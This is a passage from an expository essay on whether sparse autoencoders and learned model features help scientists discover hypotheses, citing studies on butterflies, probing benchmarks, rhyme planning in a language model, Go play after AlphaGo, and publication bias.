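In ecology, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to find visible traits without specifying them in advance. They trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on the image model DINOv3. To compare two subspecies of butterfly, they gave each feature a selectivity score:

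selectivity = 2 · |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of photographs of each subspecies, and U/(n₁n₂) is the share of pairs of photographs, one from each subspecies, in which the feature is more active on the first subspecies. If that share is 90%, the selectivity is 0.8. If the feature doesn't distinguish the subspecies, the share is 50% and the selectivity is 0.

They applied this method to *Heliconius* butterflies, whose subspecies can look very similar because they mimic each other. The highest-scoring features included wing traits that experts already use to tell the subspecies apart, although the method had received only the subspecies labels. In photographs of fish, other features picked out parts such as the head and the dorsal fin.

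Beattie and colleagues deliberately searched for known traits so that they could check the answers. They leave the discovery of unknown traits to future work, so their study validates a method but doesn't yet report a new idea. It also gives a rough estimate of how much the method misses. On a collection of everyday scenes, they checked whether each labelled kind of object had a feature that matched it reasonably well. A standard SAE had a matching feature for 26% of the kinds, compared with 8% for principal component analysis. A version that trains several nested dictionaries reached about 40%. If unknown traits are as hard to find as known objects, even this version would miss most of them.

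A high selectivity score doesn't guarantee that a feature represents a biological trait either. If photographers took pictures of one subspecies in brighter light, a feature for brightness would also separate the two. A biologist has to look at the highlighted part of the wing to decide whether the feature represents a biological trait.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

While some researchers were using SAEs to generate hypotheses, others were losing confidence in them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes on the original representation did better and took little compute. Because of this and similar results, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

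In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tried conditions that might have favored SAEs, with few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels. The SAE features did not consistently beat simple alternatives. Their informal summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

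Peng and colleagues accept these results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. In all these tasks, the researcher names a concept in advance and the method has to detect it. This puts an SAE at a disadvantage, because its features only approximate the original representation and can't contain more information about the concept. When researchers don't know which concept they are looking for, they can't train a probe for it, but they can search through an SAE's features. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher doesn't know that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it attracts readers to headlines.

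They point to HypotheSAEs and to a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a closely related method to look inside a language model. The model wrote the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and went on to write a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and the researchers confirmed it with experiments that altered the model's internal state. The researchers studying the judges could not test an idea by intervening in this way.

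The reply makes a good argument that a feature's errors matter less when researchers use it to find hypotheses. Once a researcher has put a hypothesis into words, they can label the texts directly and no longer need the feature. If headlines about coffee seem to attract clicks only because the feature also responds to coffins, the researcher will see this in the labels. The same flaw causes mistakes every time someone uses the feature as a detector. But labelling catches only false hypotheses. If a concept has no feature, or its feature misses most of the relevant texts, the researcher never sees the hypothesis.

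The comparison on headlines supports the distinction most directly, since the SAE method found 15 significant hypotheses and the next best method found 5. But Peng and colleagues are the same five people who developed HypotheSAEs, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The butterfly study also fits the distinction, although it only recovered known traits.

Other evidence counts against a sharp division between discovery and work with known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried tasks that resemble discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and spotting poor-quality data. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. The studies of knots, judges and AlphaZero led to new ideas without SAEs. SAEs can help with discovery, but they aren't the only way, and researchers have to show their advantage over simpler methods for each task.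 Peng and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they expect better SAEs to become useful for known concepts as well.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than those of earlier years.

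So people did get better at Go in real games, which the AlphaZero teaching study didn't measure. But the data cannot show what they learned. A professional who grasps a new principle will score higher, but so will one who memorises the openings a program plays most often without understanding why they work, especially when another program does the scoring. Players could also use the programs to find their own mistakes faster, as they might with a very strong coach.

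None of these explanations requires players to have learned from a representation. Players usually see a program's outputs, namely its recommended moves and its estimates of who is winning. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving players positions that look unlike those in the programs' games but call for the same principle. Players who had only copied moves would have no advantage in those positions.

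### What case reports leave out

Every case in which features led to an idea was published because something came of it. Nobody knows how many researchers trained an SAE on their data, read through the features and found nothing. If a researcher tests 20 hypotheses at the 5% level and all are false, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significant. A correction within the study accounts for those 20 tests, but not for tests in other studies that were never published. Movva and colleagues at least report that 15 of their 60 hypotheses failed.

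People can also read a familiar explanation into a feature. People who named features in image networks were most confident about the network whose features they located least accurately, and a scientist with a favourite theory may be even easier to convince. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want scientists to learn from machines' representations, but they warn that explanations produced after the fact can "create a false sense of understanding". They ask for tests of whether an explanation is stable and matches what influences the model. Passing these tests would show only that the explanation is right about the model, which may itself be wrong about the world.

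Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend the warning to whole fields and describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test. And they may believe the tool has no standpoint, although it reflects its data and its makers. If many researchers in a field rely on the same tools, they may publish more while understanding less.

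The second illusion is a particular risk with lists of features. A dictionary with thousands of entries contains only what the underlying model represents and the SAE separates, but its size may make a researcher who has searched all of it feel that nothing is left to find. In the judges' case, no algorithm would have found anything about faces if the researchers had not chosen to include mug shots in the data.

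It is also hard to know whether researchers would have reached the same ideas without the learned features. An economist who spent a week in a courtroom might have noticed that judges are kinder to tidy defendants. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same data, letting only one group use the learned features, and counting how many of each group's hypotheses hold up on new data. HypotheSAEs was compared in a similar way with other programs, but not with people.
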